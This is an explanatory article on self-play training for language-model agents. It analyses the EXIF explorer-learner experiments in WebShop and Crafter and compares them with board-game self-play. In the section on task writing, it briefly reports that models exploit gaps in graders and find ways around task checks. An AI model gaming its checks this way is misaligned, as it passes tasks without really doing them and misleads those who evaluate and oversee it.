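# Self-play between identical language-model agents that generate their own training data

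## Language-model agents, their training data and self-play

Self-play between language-model agents is a family of training methods in which copies of one model produce the data that improves one or both of them. One copy sets tasks and the other attempts them, then a training algorithm adjusts the second copy's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) based on the results. In some versions, the task-setting copy first acts in an environment, such as a website or a game, and then turns what it did into a task with a worked solution. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2025) tried this with two copies of the same small model in *Automated Skill Discovery for Language Agents through Exploration and Iterative Feedback*. They named their method EXIF and likened this setup to self-play.

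Self-play between identical language-model agents is attractive because nobody has to write the training data. But the agents have the same knowledge, so it is unclear what one could learn from the other.

### An agent in a text-based shop

A language model takes text as input and outputs text. It becomes an agent when a program connects it to an environment in a loop. At each step, the program shows the model an observation (text that describes the current situation), the model outputs an action, and the environment changes. An instruction states what the agent should achieve. The record of one whole attempt is a trajectory, $\tau = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_T, a_T)$, where $o_t$ is the observation and $a_t$ the action at step $t$. In this setting researchers call the model a policy and write it $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. The policy assigns a probability to each possible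 action, given the instruction, the recent history and the current observation.

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) built an environment of this kind in *WebShop*, a simulated online store with 1.18 million products copied from Amazon. An agent can type a query on the search page but can only click on every other page. One instruction is to buy black-and-blue sneakers that can cope with rain, have soft soles and cost less than 90 dollars. In a good trajectory, the agent searches for waterproof black and blue sneakers, clicks a promising result, perhaps opens the description to check the sole, selects the colour and clicks the button to buy.

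The attempt ends with a purchase, which a program scores. The score is the share of the requirements that the purchase meets, multiplied by a factor that lowers the score if the product is the wrong type. The sneaker instruction has four requirements (waterproof, soft sole, colour, price), so a shoe that fails one of them gets 3/4. Only a score of 1 counts as a success, so the average score can be much higher than the success rate. The seven best human shoppers whom Yao and colleagues trained averaged 82.1 points out of 100 but fully satisfied only 59.6% of the instructions.

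### Imitation and reward

The simplest way to train such an agent is to give it good trajectories to imitate. This is supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues write its loss, the quantity that training drives down, as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{t=1}^{T_j}\log \pi_\theta\big(a_t^{(j)} \mid h_t^{(j)}, o_t^{(j)}, I^{(j)}\big)$$

Here $j$ counts the $M$ trajectories, $t$ counts the steps in each, $h$ is the history and $I$ the instruction. The loss is the negative sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the recorded actions. An action to which the model already gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while an action at 0.01 adds 4.6, so most of the loss comes from actions the model was unlikely to choose. The sum covers only actions, so the model does not learn to predict the shop's pages. It also has no term for whether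 an action was any good, so if the demonstrator clicked the wrong size, the model learns to do the same.

Reinforcement learning does not need demonstrations. The model makes its own attempts, something scores them, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more probable. For chatbots, the scorer had usually been a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people will prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, replaced that network with a verification function, which gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing for any other, and introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The objective also penalises the model for drifting far from where it started. The training set held about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems with known answers and half instructions with constraints that a program can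 check. The verifier is whatever decides that an attempt succeeded, which in the shop is the scoring program.

Fine-tuning requires a task, a worked line of reasoning and an answer, whereas RLVR requires only the task and the answer, because the model supplies the reasoning (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, *Absolute Zero*, 2025). Barber and Denain, who surveyed the trade in training environments for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026, report that one good trajectory is enough for fine-tuning, but that reinforcement learning needs several sufficiently different attempts at the same task to provide a training signal.

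Why they must differ is easiest to see in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for RLVR. GRPO samples a group of $G$ attempts at one task and gives each an advantage, a number for how much better it did than the rest of its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then raises the probability of the actions in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others, within limits on how far a single update can go. An older algorithm, PPO, relied on a separate network to estimate how well an attempt ought to have gone. As Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, explain, GRPO gets by with the group average.

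Suppose an agent makes four attempts at the sneaker task. The table gives two scores for each attempt, first as plain success or failure and then with the shop's partial credit.

| Attempt | Success or failure | Advantage | Partial credit | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a shoe that meets all four requirements | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.00 |
| Never selects the colour | 0 | −0.58 | 0.75 | +0.33 |
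| Buys a shoe for 95 dollars | 0 | −0.58 | 0.75 | +0.33 |
| Runs out of steps and buys nothing | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.67 |

In the first scoring, the mean is 0.25. The squared deviations are 0.5625 for the success and 0.0625 for each failure, which average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is 0.433. The successful attempt therefore gets 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 and each failure gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. (This calculation follows Li and colleagues in dividing by the group size to compute the standard deviation; dividing by three would give 1.5 and −0.5.) What the agent learns depends heavily on the verifier, since with partial credit the attempt that forgot the colour scores above average, and training would make it somewhat more likely.

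If all four attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026) call this reward collapse in *Explorer-Zero*. It is common on hard tasks, where an agent that succeeds one time in twenty will fail all four attempts about 81% of the time.

### Who writes the tasks

Both methods use material that people have mostly had to write. *WebShop*'s catalogue was copied automatically, but crowd workers still had to write 12,087 instructions, and Yao and colleagues recruited and trained 13 people to record demonstrations, collecting more than 1,600. Tasks are also fairly easy to write for a shop, because an agent can buy any product in it. Liu, Belli and colleagues point out that in other environments, the author of a task has to work out what the current state permits, specify a meaningful change to it and define a check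 for that change, and the check has to hold up against a model that will exploit any gap in it. Their example is AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, whose creators reported that generating the data took five months of human effort.

Several of the 18 people Barber and Denain interviewed, who work at AI laboratories and the start-ups that supply them, put the price of one task at between 200 and 2,000 dollars. Barber and Denain cite a news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over a billion dollars on environments in a year, and they compare this with a projected 19 billion dollars for research computing at OpenAI in 2026. Money alone therefore does not seem to be the limit, and the interviewees found quality hard to achieve. A grader needs many rounds of repair before models stop finding ways around it, and a company that hires more task writers has more work to inspect. Bad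 tasks also waste money on computing, because by one estimate they quote, training uses around 2,400 dollars of computing on each task.

Some obstacles would remain even with a larger budget. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPADE* that a fixed pool of environments, whether built by people or programs, stops helping once the agent has exhausted it. Zhao and colleagues write that the strongest models have no stronger model to imitate, and that a system more capable than people may have little to learn from tasks people set.

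### Playing against a copy, and setting tasks for one

Self-play produces training experience without human examples. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) traces it to game-playing programs as far back as 1959. For language models, *Search Self-play* (2025) defines it generally as training in which the model takes different roles in a system of several agents, and the outcomes, computed by the rules of the game, are used to update its policy.

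In symmetric self-play, both copies have the same role and opposed aims. The standard example is chess, a zero-sum game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. AlphaZero, the best-known system, learned chess by playing against itself. This setup solves the problem of finding training data because the rules define the task and determine the winner, and the opponent improves at the same rate as the player. *SPIRAL* (2025) applies the same method to language models, which play zero-sum games against themselves, and finds that the reasoning they develop carries over beyond the games.

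Most tasks people want an agent to do, such as buying something from a shop, are not contests, however. Asymmetric self-play handles these by giving the copies different jobs. A proposer sets tasks, and a learner (called a solver, executor or student in many papers) carries them out. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) describes the version that researchers used for robot arms, in which the proposer earns a reward when the learner fails and the learner earns one when it succeeds. On paper the aims are opposed, as in chess, but the proposer could win every time by setting impossible tasks, which would teach the learner nothing. Chess has rules that exclude impossible positions and determine the result, whereas asymmetric self-play needs some other way to ensure that tasks are possible and to check whether the learner has succeeded.

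*Absolute Zero* uses a Python interpreter to check answers. In one of its three task types, the proposer writes a short program and an input for it. The interpreter runs the program and records the output, so the proposer does not need to know the answer. If the program crashes, the task is not added to the task pool. The learner then sees the program and the input, predicts the output, and earns a reward if its prediction matches the recorded output.

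### What "identical" can mean

Papers that describe two identical agents can mean different things by the term. In *Absolute Zero*, one model plays both roles under different prompts, and rewards from both roles update its single set of weights. Liu, Yu and colleagues also use shared-weight copies of this kind. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), which trains a model to turn verbal descriptions into formal optimisation problems, describes the hoped-for benefit. Practice at reconstructing a formulation from its description should also help the model propose well-formed problems. Presumably, sharing weights can also spread bad habits from one role to the other.

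*R-Zero* (2025) starts two models, a Challenger and a Solver, from one base model and then optimises them separately. Copies made this way are identical only until the first update, after which they may diverge. An improvement in one then reaches the other only through the tasks and results they exchange.

In EXIF, the teacher, called the explorer, is a frozen copy. Yang and colleagues' pseudocode updates only the learner's weights, so when both models start as Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, the explorer keeps its original weights throughout while it produces the data. In *Explorer-Zero*, by contrast, each model is frozen only while the other trains, and then they swap.

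Two copies with the same weights can still differ in what they have seen. The solver in *Explorer-Zero* gets the task description but not the trajectory the proposer used to make it, and the learner in *Absolute Zero* has not seen Python's output. Without some such difference, there would be little reason to expect one copy to teach the other anything. Liu, Yu and colleagues criticize earlier work on this point. When both roles draw only on the same internal knowledge, they argue, the proposer cannot pose challenges beyond it, and the pair tends to amplify its own errors. Acting in an environment is one way to bring in information that neither copy had at the start.

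### The explorer-learner loop

An explorer is a proposer that acts in the environment and makes tasks out of what it did. In the shop it begins without an instruction. It might browse as an invented customer, search for phone accessories and buy a USB adapter for 13.80 dollars. It then reads its trajectory and writes an instruction that the trajectory fulfils, such as a request for an adapter that connects a camera to a phone, for less than 15 dollars. The completed purchase shows that it can be made in the shop, but the explorer may still describe it badly. The instruction and trajectory together make one training example. Yang and colleagues had the explorer make 250 shopping trips per round. After each batch, supervised fine-tuning trains the learner to produce the recorded actions when given the instruction. The learner then attempts a set of tasks, and the explorer reads a sample of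 the learner's successes and failures. From these it writes a few lines of advice, such as to use more detailed search terms or to click on sizes and colours, which the explorer follows on its next round of trips.

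## One model as explorer and learner: the EXIF experiment

In most of the EXIF experiments, the two agents are different models. The explorer, which Yang and colleagues call Alice, is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The learner, Bob, is one of two much smaller open models, Qwen2.5-7B or Llama3.1-8B. The paper pairs identical agents only in an additional study near the end, in much less detail, so nearly all the evidence about which parts of the loop matter comes from the mixed pairs.

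### Shopping first, instructions afterwards

An agent with an assignment draws its next action from $\pi(a_t \mid h_t, o_t, g)$, where $g$ is the goal. In the first round, the explorer acts without one:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\phi(\cdot \mid h_t, o_t)$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the explorer's weights. Yang and colleagues drop $g$ because a model that does not know the environment may pick a goal that nobody could achieve. But a model with no purpose tends to act at random, so they give it a vague one. In the shop, they give the explorer a different invented persona for each trip and prompt it to take any valid action that seems interesting and to finish with a purchase. A trip can last up to ten steps, and they leave it out of the training data if the explorer has not bought anything by then.

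The explorer sees a list of its earlier actions with the search terms removed. If it could see them, it would try every option to find a product that matched, in effect treating the query as a goal.

The prompt for turning a finished trip into a customer's request requires the request to mention any colour or size that the explorer clicked, set a price limit, and leave out the product's name. The request should also give more weight to the search terms than to the product's details. This last rule looks risky, because a search can return products that fit the query badly. If the explorer searched for a waterproof bag and bought one that is not waterproof, the request may still ask for a waterproof bag, and the learner would then imitate a wrong purchase.

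The explorer also writes a short rationale for each action, as if it had been following the instruction all along. These rationales are fictional, since the explorer had no instruction when it acted, but they may still help the learner because they tie each action to something in the instruction.

### From four moves to a training example

The second environment is Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft. Its benchmark has 22 achievements, ranging from collecting a sapling to mining a diamond. Yang and colleagues convert the game's images into text that lists the agent's health, food, drink and energy, its inventory, the objects nearby and the tile it is facing. One of the agent's 17 actions, "do", interacts with whatever is in front of it, so the same action chops a tree, drinks from a lake or hits a zombie.

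The explorer plays 50 episodes per round, each up to 100 steps long, and its only assignment is to survive. Because such an episode is not a single task, a program cuts it into pieces. Whenever the agent's status, inventory or surroundings change, the program keeps the four most recent observation-action pairs.

Suppose the explorer is carrying wood and stone. It moves left, moves down, places a crafting table and makes a stone sword. After the last action, the inventory contains a sword that was not there before, and the program cuts out the segment

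$$(o_{t-3}, a_{t-3},\; o_{t-2}, a_{t-2},\; o_{t-1}, a_{t-1},\; o_t, a_t)$$

The explorer model then reads the four pairs and states in about ten words what the agent was trying to do. Its prompt includes an instruction to focus on the most recent action and a note that an action beginning with "make" near a table means the agent is making a tool. The model would probably write something like "craft a stone sword". The label and the four pairs form one training example. Placing the table also used up wood, so the same stretch of play should give a second example, ending one step earlier, with a label about the table.

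Making a sword is clearly feasible, because the explorer has just made one. The first two moves may not have contributed to it. The explorer may have been walking towards water, but the learner imitates those steps regardless. A round produces roughly 1,500 pairs. At four pairs per segment, that is about 375 segments, or seven or eight per episode.

These tasks are grounded, but less firmly than they might seem, because each episode starts with a random status and inventory. Yang and colleagues exclude only illogical combinations, such as a stone pickaxe for an agent that has never had a wooden one. An explorer that starts with the right materials can therefore craft an advanced tool without having worked out how to get those materials. Reaching such states is a large part of the game's difficulty, and the random starts remove some of it.

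### How advice reaches the learner

After each round of fine-tuning in the shop, the learner attempts 50 tasks from the benchmark's validation set. The explorer model receives six of these attempts, two successes and four failures. A reward of 0.5 separates successes from failures, so the sneakers in the wrong colour, which score 3/4, could count as a success here but not under the benchmark's own standard.

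The explorer model writes at most two points of advice based on these six attempts. After an early round, it attributed low rewards to broad search queries and repeated clicks on the same item. Two rounds later, it recommended clicking more on sizes and other attributes. Crafter has no validation tasks, so the explorer model reads 20 of the learner's free runs instead. Its advice in Crafter moved from practising stone tools to gathering materials for iron ones, and it added that making more wooden tools was redundant.

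The advice, $F^{(k)}$, goes into the explorer's prompt for the next round:

$$a_t \sim \pi_\phi(\cdot \mid h_t, o_t, F^{(k)})$$

The learner trains on actions that the explorer chose after reading the advice, but has only the instruction in its own prompt, so it has to learn the recommended behaviour without seeing the advice. This matters a great deal when the explorer and learner are identical, because a copy that has just read "use more detailed search keywords" behaves differently from one that hasn't.

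The published examples show the learner improving between rounds. After the first round, a learner told to find grey men's trousers in a particular size, machine-washable and with a relaxed fit, searched for "men's pants", clicked a result and bought it. A round later, it included the washing, fit and size requirements in its query and selected the colour and size before buying. In Crafter, the learner at first tried to make a stone sword without a table. Next it placed a table but then repeated "do". It used the action that makes the sword only in the following round. The list of actions in its prompt had stated the need for a table from the beginning, so training taught the learner to apply a rule it had already been given.

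In both environments, Yang and colleagues restart the learner from the original model in every round, because further training of the previous round's model could make it generalise less well. Earlier rounds can therefore affect the final learner only through the data and the advice. In Crafter, keeping the old data helps, since each round covers different skills and the learner would otherwise forget some. In the shop, it makes little difference, which suggests that the shop loop is mainly a search for good advice, followed by a single round of fine-tuning on about 250 shopping trips in which the explorer followed that advice. If so, an obvious control would be to put the final advice directly into the original model's prompt and see how well it shops. The published comparisons don't include this control, so they don't show how much of the improvement required training.

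### What the mixed pairs achieved

Yang and colleagues tested the shop agents on 500 tasks that the loop had not used, and reported average reward and full successes. For Crafter, they measured skills learned and progress. To count skills, they gave the agent an explicit instruction and the items it needed, and counted a skill as learned if at least five of ten attempts succeeded. Progress was the average share of the 22 achievements that the agent reached in a single run, starting with nothing.

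The experiment compares EXIF with two simpler ways of producing the data. In the proposal-first version, GPT-4o writes tasks without exploring first and then tries to carry them out. The other version explores first but has no feedback.

| Model and training data | Shop reward | Shop success | Crafter skills | Crafter progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no training | 16.5 | 11.4% | 15 | 35.5% |
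| Qwen2.5-7B, no training | 23.2 | 5.0% | 9 | 11.6% |
| Qwen, proposal-first | 38.6 | 6.6% | 10 | 24.5% |
| Qwen, exploration without feedback | 42.1 | 6.6% | 11 | 26.2% |
| Qwen, EXIF | 52.6 | 12.4% | 15 | 30.4% |
| Llama3.1-8B, no training | 2.0 | 0.0% | 7 | 11.4% |
| Llama, proposal-first | 27.2 | 2.0% | 11 | 23.5% |
| Llama, exploration without feedback | 38.1 | 3.0% | 12 | 27.0% |
| Llama, EXIF | 53.7 | 7.0% | 14 | 31.9% |

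Qwen's reward in the shop more than doubled, but it fully succeeded on only 62 of the 500 tasks, up from 25. The average score of a failed attempt rose from about 19 points to about 46, so most of the improvement came from buying products that were nearly right. Yang and colleagues attribute the low success rate to the difficulty of finding the exact item with every attribute. The contrast is sharper for Llama, whose reward rose by more than 50 points while its success rate rose by only seven percentage points.

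The Crafter results look better. Qwen went from 9 skills to 15, as many as GPT-4o. Starting from nothing, it averaged between six and seven achievements per run, up from two or three. The remaining gap between skills and progress probably has more to do with the game than with training on four-step segments, which could teach single skills without teaching the agent to chain them. GPT-4o has much the same gap and never trained on any segments.

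### Feasible tasks helped less than feedback

The main argument for exploring first is that it yields usable data. Yang and colleagues count an example as valid if its instruction is feasible in the environment and its trajectory matches the instruction. By this standard, 85% of the exploration-first data was valid in the shop and 70% in Crafter, compared with less than 30% of the proposal-first data. They refer to an appendix for details but do not explain there who or what judged validity. The invalid proposals include cooking raw beef in a furnace and placing a torch in a cave. Both would make sense in Minecraft, a similar game that GPT-4o was presumably drawing on, but Crafter has neither torches nor cooked beef.

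The exploration-first data did not train a much better agent, despite the large gap in validity. On Qwen, with 1,000 trajectories each, it gave 42.1 points of reward against 38.6, and the success rates were identical. In Crafter the difference was one skill, which could easily be luck, because an agent that succeeds at a skill half the time has a 62% chance of passing a test that requires at least five successes in ten attempts. The gap in reward was larger on Llama, 38.1 against 27.2, but there the exploration-first run had twice as many trajectories.

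A likely explanation is that bad examples are still useful. If the explorer sets out to buy a red lamp and ends up with a blue one, the trajectory still contains a working search, a click on a product and a purchase, and in this shop a learner earns partial credit for those steps. The proposal-first baseline was also fairly weak. More than 70% of its data was invalid, so it evidently kept many failed attempts. A version that filtered them out would have been a harder test of whether exploring first is necessary.

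Feedback made a bigger difference. With the same number of trajectories, it raised Qwen's reward in the shop by 10.5 points and nearly doubled the success rate, and in Crafter it added four skills. Without feedback, performance levelled off after one or two rounds, however much data the explorer produced. Yang and colleagues put the benefit in the shop at nearly 50%, though their results show 41% for Llama and 25% for Qwen.

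But feedback in the shop has an advantage over the other two methods because it draws on 50 tasks of the same kind as the test tasks, together with their rewards. Some of the improvement may come from this information about the benchmark and not from the explorer's assessment of the learner. The Crafter result is better evidence in this respect, since the advice there came from free play without scored tasks.

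### Learning from a poor shopper

GPT-4o earned a reward of 16.5 in the shop, lower than that of the untrained Qwen it was supposed to teach. Yang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o did not know the environment well either. However, GPT-4o fully satisfied 11.4% of the requests, compared with only 5.0% for Qwen. Its reward was still lower because its failed attempts averaged only about 6 points. Even a rough match earns partial credit, so most of those attempts probably ended without a purchase, while Qwen probably more often bought something that didn't fully match the request.

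The learner could reach 52.6 points with data from such a teacher because the explorer's job is much easier than the learner's. The explorer never has to satisfy a request, because the request comes afterwards and describes whatever it bought. The data exclude trips without a purchase, which are probably GPT-4o's main weakness as a shopper. The remaining trips all show a completed purchase, with an instruction that usually fits. From these trips, a learner can pick up how to complete a purchase and how the words of a request correspond to search terms and clicks.

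The published examples suggest that the learner acquired a fairly simple routine. By the third round, it copied almost the whole request into the search box, including the price limit, then clicked a result, selected the colour and size, and bought the item without comparing products. Yang and colleagues had expected the explorer to develop more advanced navigation, such as paging through results or backtracking, but found that these behaviours lowered performance. The simple routine would produce about the results they observed, with many purchases nearly right and few exactly right.

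In the shop, the learner seems to have learned mostly from the shop's responses, the selection of completed trips and the advice, not just from GPT-4o's ability. A weaker explorer might therefore do nearly as well.

### Qwen teaches Qwen

To test this, Yang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B, so that the same model explored, wrote the instructions, gave the advice and learned. They report a significant improvement over the untrained model in both environments. In the shop, the learner nearly matched the one that GPT-4o had taught, but the scores appear only in a chart, so the exact gap is hard to determine.

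They make no such claim about Crafter, which suggests that GPT-4o remained the better explorer there. That would fit the other results, since GPT-4o could already perform 15 of the 22 skills and untrained Qwen only 9, and an explorer cannot produce training data for a skill it never performs. In the shop, every completed purchase is a usable example, and Qwen was already fairly good at completing them. The benefit of a stronger explorer therefore seems to depend on how much of the environment a weak one can reach.

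The model can improve by imitating itself because the examples differ from how the learner typically behaves when it has a request to fulfil. Fine-tuning on that typical behaviour should change very little. The examples come from a copy that was free to buy anything, and they exclude its failed trips. From the second round on, that copy also had written advice. Each example pairs the copy's actions with an instruction that they fulfil, at least roughly. The original Qwen could produce all of these actions, but did not reliably produce them in response to the right request.

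The comparison to self-play is limited. The phases alternate, but the agents never switch roles and the explorer stays frozen. The two agents are therefore no longer identical after the first round of training, and only the advice in the explorer's prompt changes from round to round. In the robot-arm work that the comparison comes from, the agent that sets the goals also learns.

A frozen explorer limits what the training data can cover. If the original Qwen cannot reach some part of the environment, even with good advice, the data will never include examples of it. The trained learner might be able to get there, but it never explores. Copying the learner's new weights into the explorer after each round would keep the two agents identical and let the explorer improve too, but it would also pass on any bad habits the learner had picked up. The experiment does not try this, so it cannot show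 whether such a system would keep improving or deteriorate.

The 85% and 70% validity rates come from the main experiments, and there is no separate figure for data that Qwen produced. Qwen may well write less accurate instructions than GPT-4o. There is also no version of the identical pair without feedback, so it's unclear whether a model with seven billion weights can diagnose its own copy's mistakes or whether most of the improvement came from selecting completed trips.

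A pair of Llama models would have been especially informative. Untrained Llama earned 2.0 points in the shop, which suggests that it hardly ever completed a purchase. Exploring is easier than filling a request, but if Llama failed at exploring too, nearly all its trips would be discarded, leaving the learner almost nothing to imitate. Qwen's success may depend on a minimum of competence that Llama lacked.

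### Human input in a loop "without any human intervention"

Yang and colleagues write that the agents improve without any human intervention. No person wrote training instructions or recorded demonstrations, which are the expensive parts of the usual approach, but people still contributed a good deal in other ways.

The 50 validation tasks and their rewards are the most direct contribution. The explorer model learns from them which attempts were good, and would otherwise have to judge that itself. Self-generated data would be most useful in environments without a set of scored tasks, but those environments would not provide this signal.

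The prompts also contain a lot of knowledge. In Crafter, they explain every action, list the materials for each tool, and recommend planning ahead and crafting upgrades. The explorer therefore reads, rather than discovers, that an iron pickaxe requires wood, coal, iron, a table and a furnace, though it still has to make one in practice. The prompt for labelling segments also explains what "do" means in front of water, grass or a cow.

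In the shop, the prompt that asks the explorer for advice already contains some. Its example is a model whose search queries lack detail, with the suggestion to make the first query very detailed. It also includes a template sentence about clicking more diverse elements. The explorer's two main pieces of advice were close to these. The diagnosis may still have been correct, since the learner's attempts do show both weaknesses. But it is hard to credit the explorer with finding them independently, and an experiment with a neutral prompt would have been easy to run.

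The form of the training instructions also comes partly from people. The prompt specifies a request that begins with words such as "Find me" and includes a condition like "price lower than XX dollars". The test instructions have the same form, so the learner practises on sentences that resemble those in the test. This is reasonable if the aim is to do well in this shop, but it makes the experiment weaker evidence that an agent can work out for itself what is worth learning in an unfamiliar environment.

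Smaller contributions include personas from a public collection, rules for cutting Crafter episodes into segments, and rules for plausible starting inventories. All of these take little work compared with writing thousands of tasks, but someone would have to redo much of that work for each new environment. The experiment covers only two environments.

### Longer loops and later results in the shop

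The success rate of 12.4% is low for this benchmark. Trained human shoppers reached 59.6%, and Lee, an EXIF co-author, describes an earlier method from the same group as super-human in the shop. That method trained a separate module to help the agent interpret web pages. *SkillRL* (2026), which trains agents by reinforcement learning and builds a library of skills from their experience, later reached 72.7%. Its task was easier in at least one respect, because its prompt lists the permitted actions at every step, whereas the EXIF agent has to find the clickable elements in the text of the page. The EXIF experiment is better evidence that a model can learn something useful from its own copy than that this is a good way to train a shopping agent.

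There does not seem to be a replication of the identical-pair result, and as of early 2026 Yang and colleagues had not revised the paper since 20 June 2025. EXIF ran for only four rounds in the shop and three in Crafter, so it is also unclear what would happen over a longer run. *Self-Evolving Agents through Privileged Retrospective Distillation* (2026) provides the closest evidence, reporting ten rounds of a different self-training method with two newer Qwen models, of 8 and 14 billion weights. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, both models ended well above their starting point, although some rounds made them worse. In ScienceWorld, where agents carry out simple science experiments, scores fluctuated around the baseline at first and improved noticeably only in later rounds, so stopping after three or four rounds can miss gains as well as failures. Scores changed very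 little over ten rounds on questions that the agent answers with a search tool.

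## How this differs from self-play in board games

After four rounds in the online shop, the EXIF learner fully satisfied 12.4% of the test requests. Programs for backgammon, Go and chess also produced their own training data, and they went from random moves to matching or beating the best human players. They started with random weights, while Qwen had already trained on a huge amount of human text, but a game supplies several things that an online shop does not.

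### Backgammon

Gerald Tesauro developed TD-Gammon at IBM in the early 1990s. Its neural network estimates how likely a player is to win from a given position, and the program picks the legal move that leads to the best estimate. In the simplest form of its learning rule, each estimate moves towards the one that follows it:

$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,[V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)]$$

Here $V(s_t)$ is the estimate at turn $t$ and $\alpha$ is a small step size. The last estimate moves towards the actual result, so over many games information about who won spreads back to the opening. MIT's *TD-Gammon* notes give the reward as 100 for a win, −100 for a loss and 0 everywhere else, and the length of training as 1.5 million games.

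Tesauro's *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995) says board games suit self-play experiments because expert play is very complex, but the inputs and the measure of performance are clear-cut. The TD-Gammon network reached a strong intermediate level with only a raw description of the board. According to Tesauro's *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play*, it came close to the world's best players after also receiving some hand-crafted features, so the strongest version was not entirely self-taught.

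The result was surprising because self-play had a poor record. Self-playing programs usually developed odd, brittle strategies that were good enough to draw with each other but weak against anyone else. Pollack and Blair (1996), in *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, attributed much of the success to the game of backgammon. They started with a network whose 4,000 weights were all zero, had it play a slightly mutated copy, and changed the weights if the copy won. This crude procedure produced a competitive player. Tesauro, in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, replied that their network was substantially weaker than his own from 1992, so the learning algorithm evidently mattered too. The game probably still helped. Dice push both copies into positions that neither would have chosen, and a game cannot end in a draw, so the copies can't settle into repeating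 the same safe games.

### The AlphaGo Zero loop

Go and chess have no dice. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero gets its improvement from search instead. Its network takes a position $s$ and outputs two things, $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$, where $\mathbf{p}$ is a probability for each move and $v$ is a prediction of who will win. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a loop that starts from random weights:

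1. At each turn, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. Each simulation repeatedly picks the move with the highest $Q + U$. $Q$ is the average value found so far after that move, and $U$ is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the program updates the averages.
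2. The number of visits to each move gives a new set of probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and the program uses these to choose its move.
3. The same player plays both sides to the end. The rules determine the winner, and each position gets a label $z$, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.
4. Training adjusts the network to reduce $$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$ The first term improves the prediction of the winner, the second makes the network's move probabilities more like those of the search, and the third keeps the weights small.
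5. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far and replaces it if it wins more than 55%. The best network then generates the next 25,000 games.

Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 30%, but the search finds that it works well and makes 1,300 of its 1,600 visits to that move. The search probability is then 81%, and training moves the network's probability from 30% towards 81%. The next search starts from a better guess and can use its visits to explore other lines of play.

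AlphaGo Zero's network can learn from a copy of itself because the copy searches before choosing a move. After 40 days of training, the network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without searching, and 5,185 when it searched first. A gap of 200 points corresponds to winning about 75% of games, so search makes a network with the same weights a much better player. EXIF relies on a similar difference between its explorer and its learner, but its explorer stays frozen. AlphaGo Zero puts the improved network back into the search, so the copy that searches gets stronger too.

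Silver, Hubert and colleagues extended the method to chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), and called the result AlphaZero. They trained a separate network for each game, dropped the 400-game test and always used the latest weights. The table combines the AlphaGo Zero matches with AlphaZero's final results from *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018).

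| Program | Training | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 3 days, 4.9 million games | AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 40 days, 29 million games | AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 | 89–11 |
| AlphaZero, chess | About 9 hours | Stockfish | 155 wins, 6 losses, 839 draws |
| AlphaZero, shogi | About 12 hours | Elmo | Won 91.2% |
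| AlphaZero, Go | About 13 days | AlphaGo Zero | Won 61% |

The short training times are a little misleading, because the 2017 runs used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips just to generate games. Still, *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that one method could be both general and strong. Silver and colleagues also trained the same kind of network as AlphaGo Zero's on human games. It predicted experts' moves better, but AlphaGo Zero, trained by self-play, was beating it within 24 hours of training.

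### When beating a copy counts as progress

Self-play works in board games for several reasons. The rules are fixed, and the program has an exact copy of them, so it can simulate what follows from any move. The rules also determine who won, so the label for each game is never wrong. The opponent is always about as strong as the player, so the player both wins and loses, which gives it something to learn from. The game also has an equilibrium that training can approach.

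In a zero-sum game, let $u(x, y)$ be the first player's expected gain when the players use strategies $x$ and $y$, which may involve chance. For finite two-player games, the minimax theorem states that

$$\max_x \min_y u(x,y) = \min_y \max_x u(x,y)$$

At an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum board game, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Each player's equilibrium strategy also guarantees at least their equilibrium payoff against any opponent. A program that reached an equilibrium by playing only itself would therefore have this guarantee even against opponents it had never played.

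Naive self-play does not always reach an equilibrium. Suppose a program for rock-paper-scissors always plays rock, and each new version trains to beat the previous one. The program switches to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. Each new version wins every game against its predecessor, but the fourth version is the same as the first. The equilibrium is to play each move at random a third of the time, and the program never gets closer to it.

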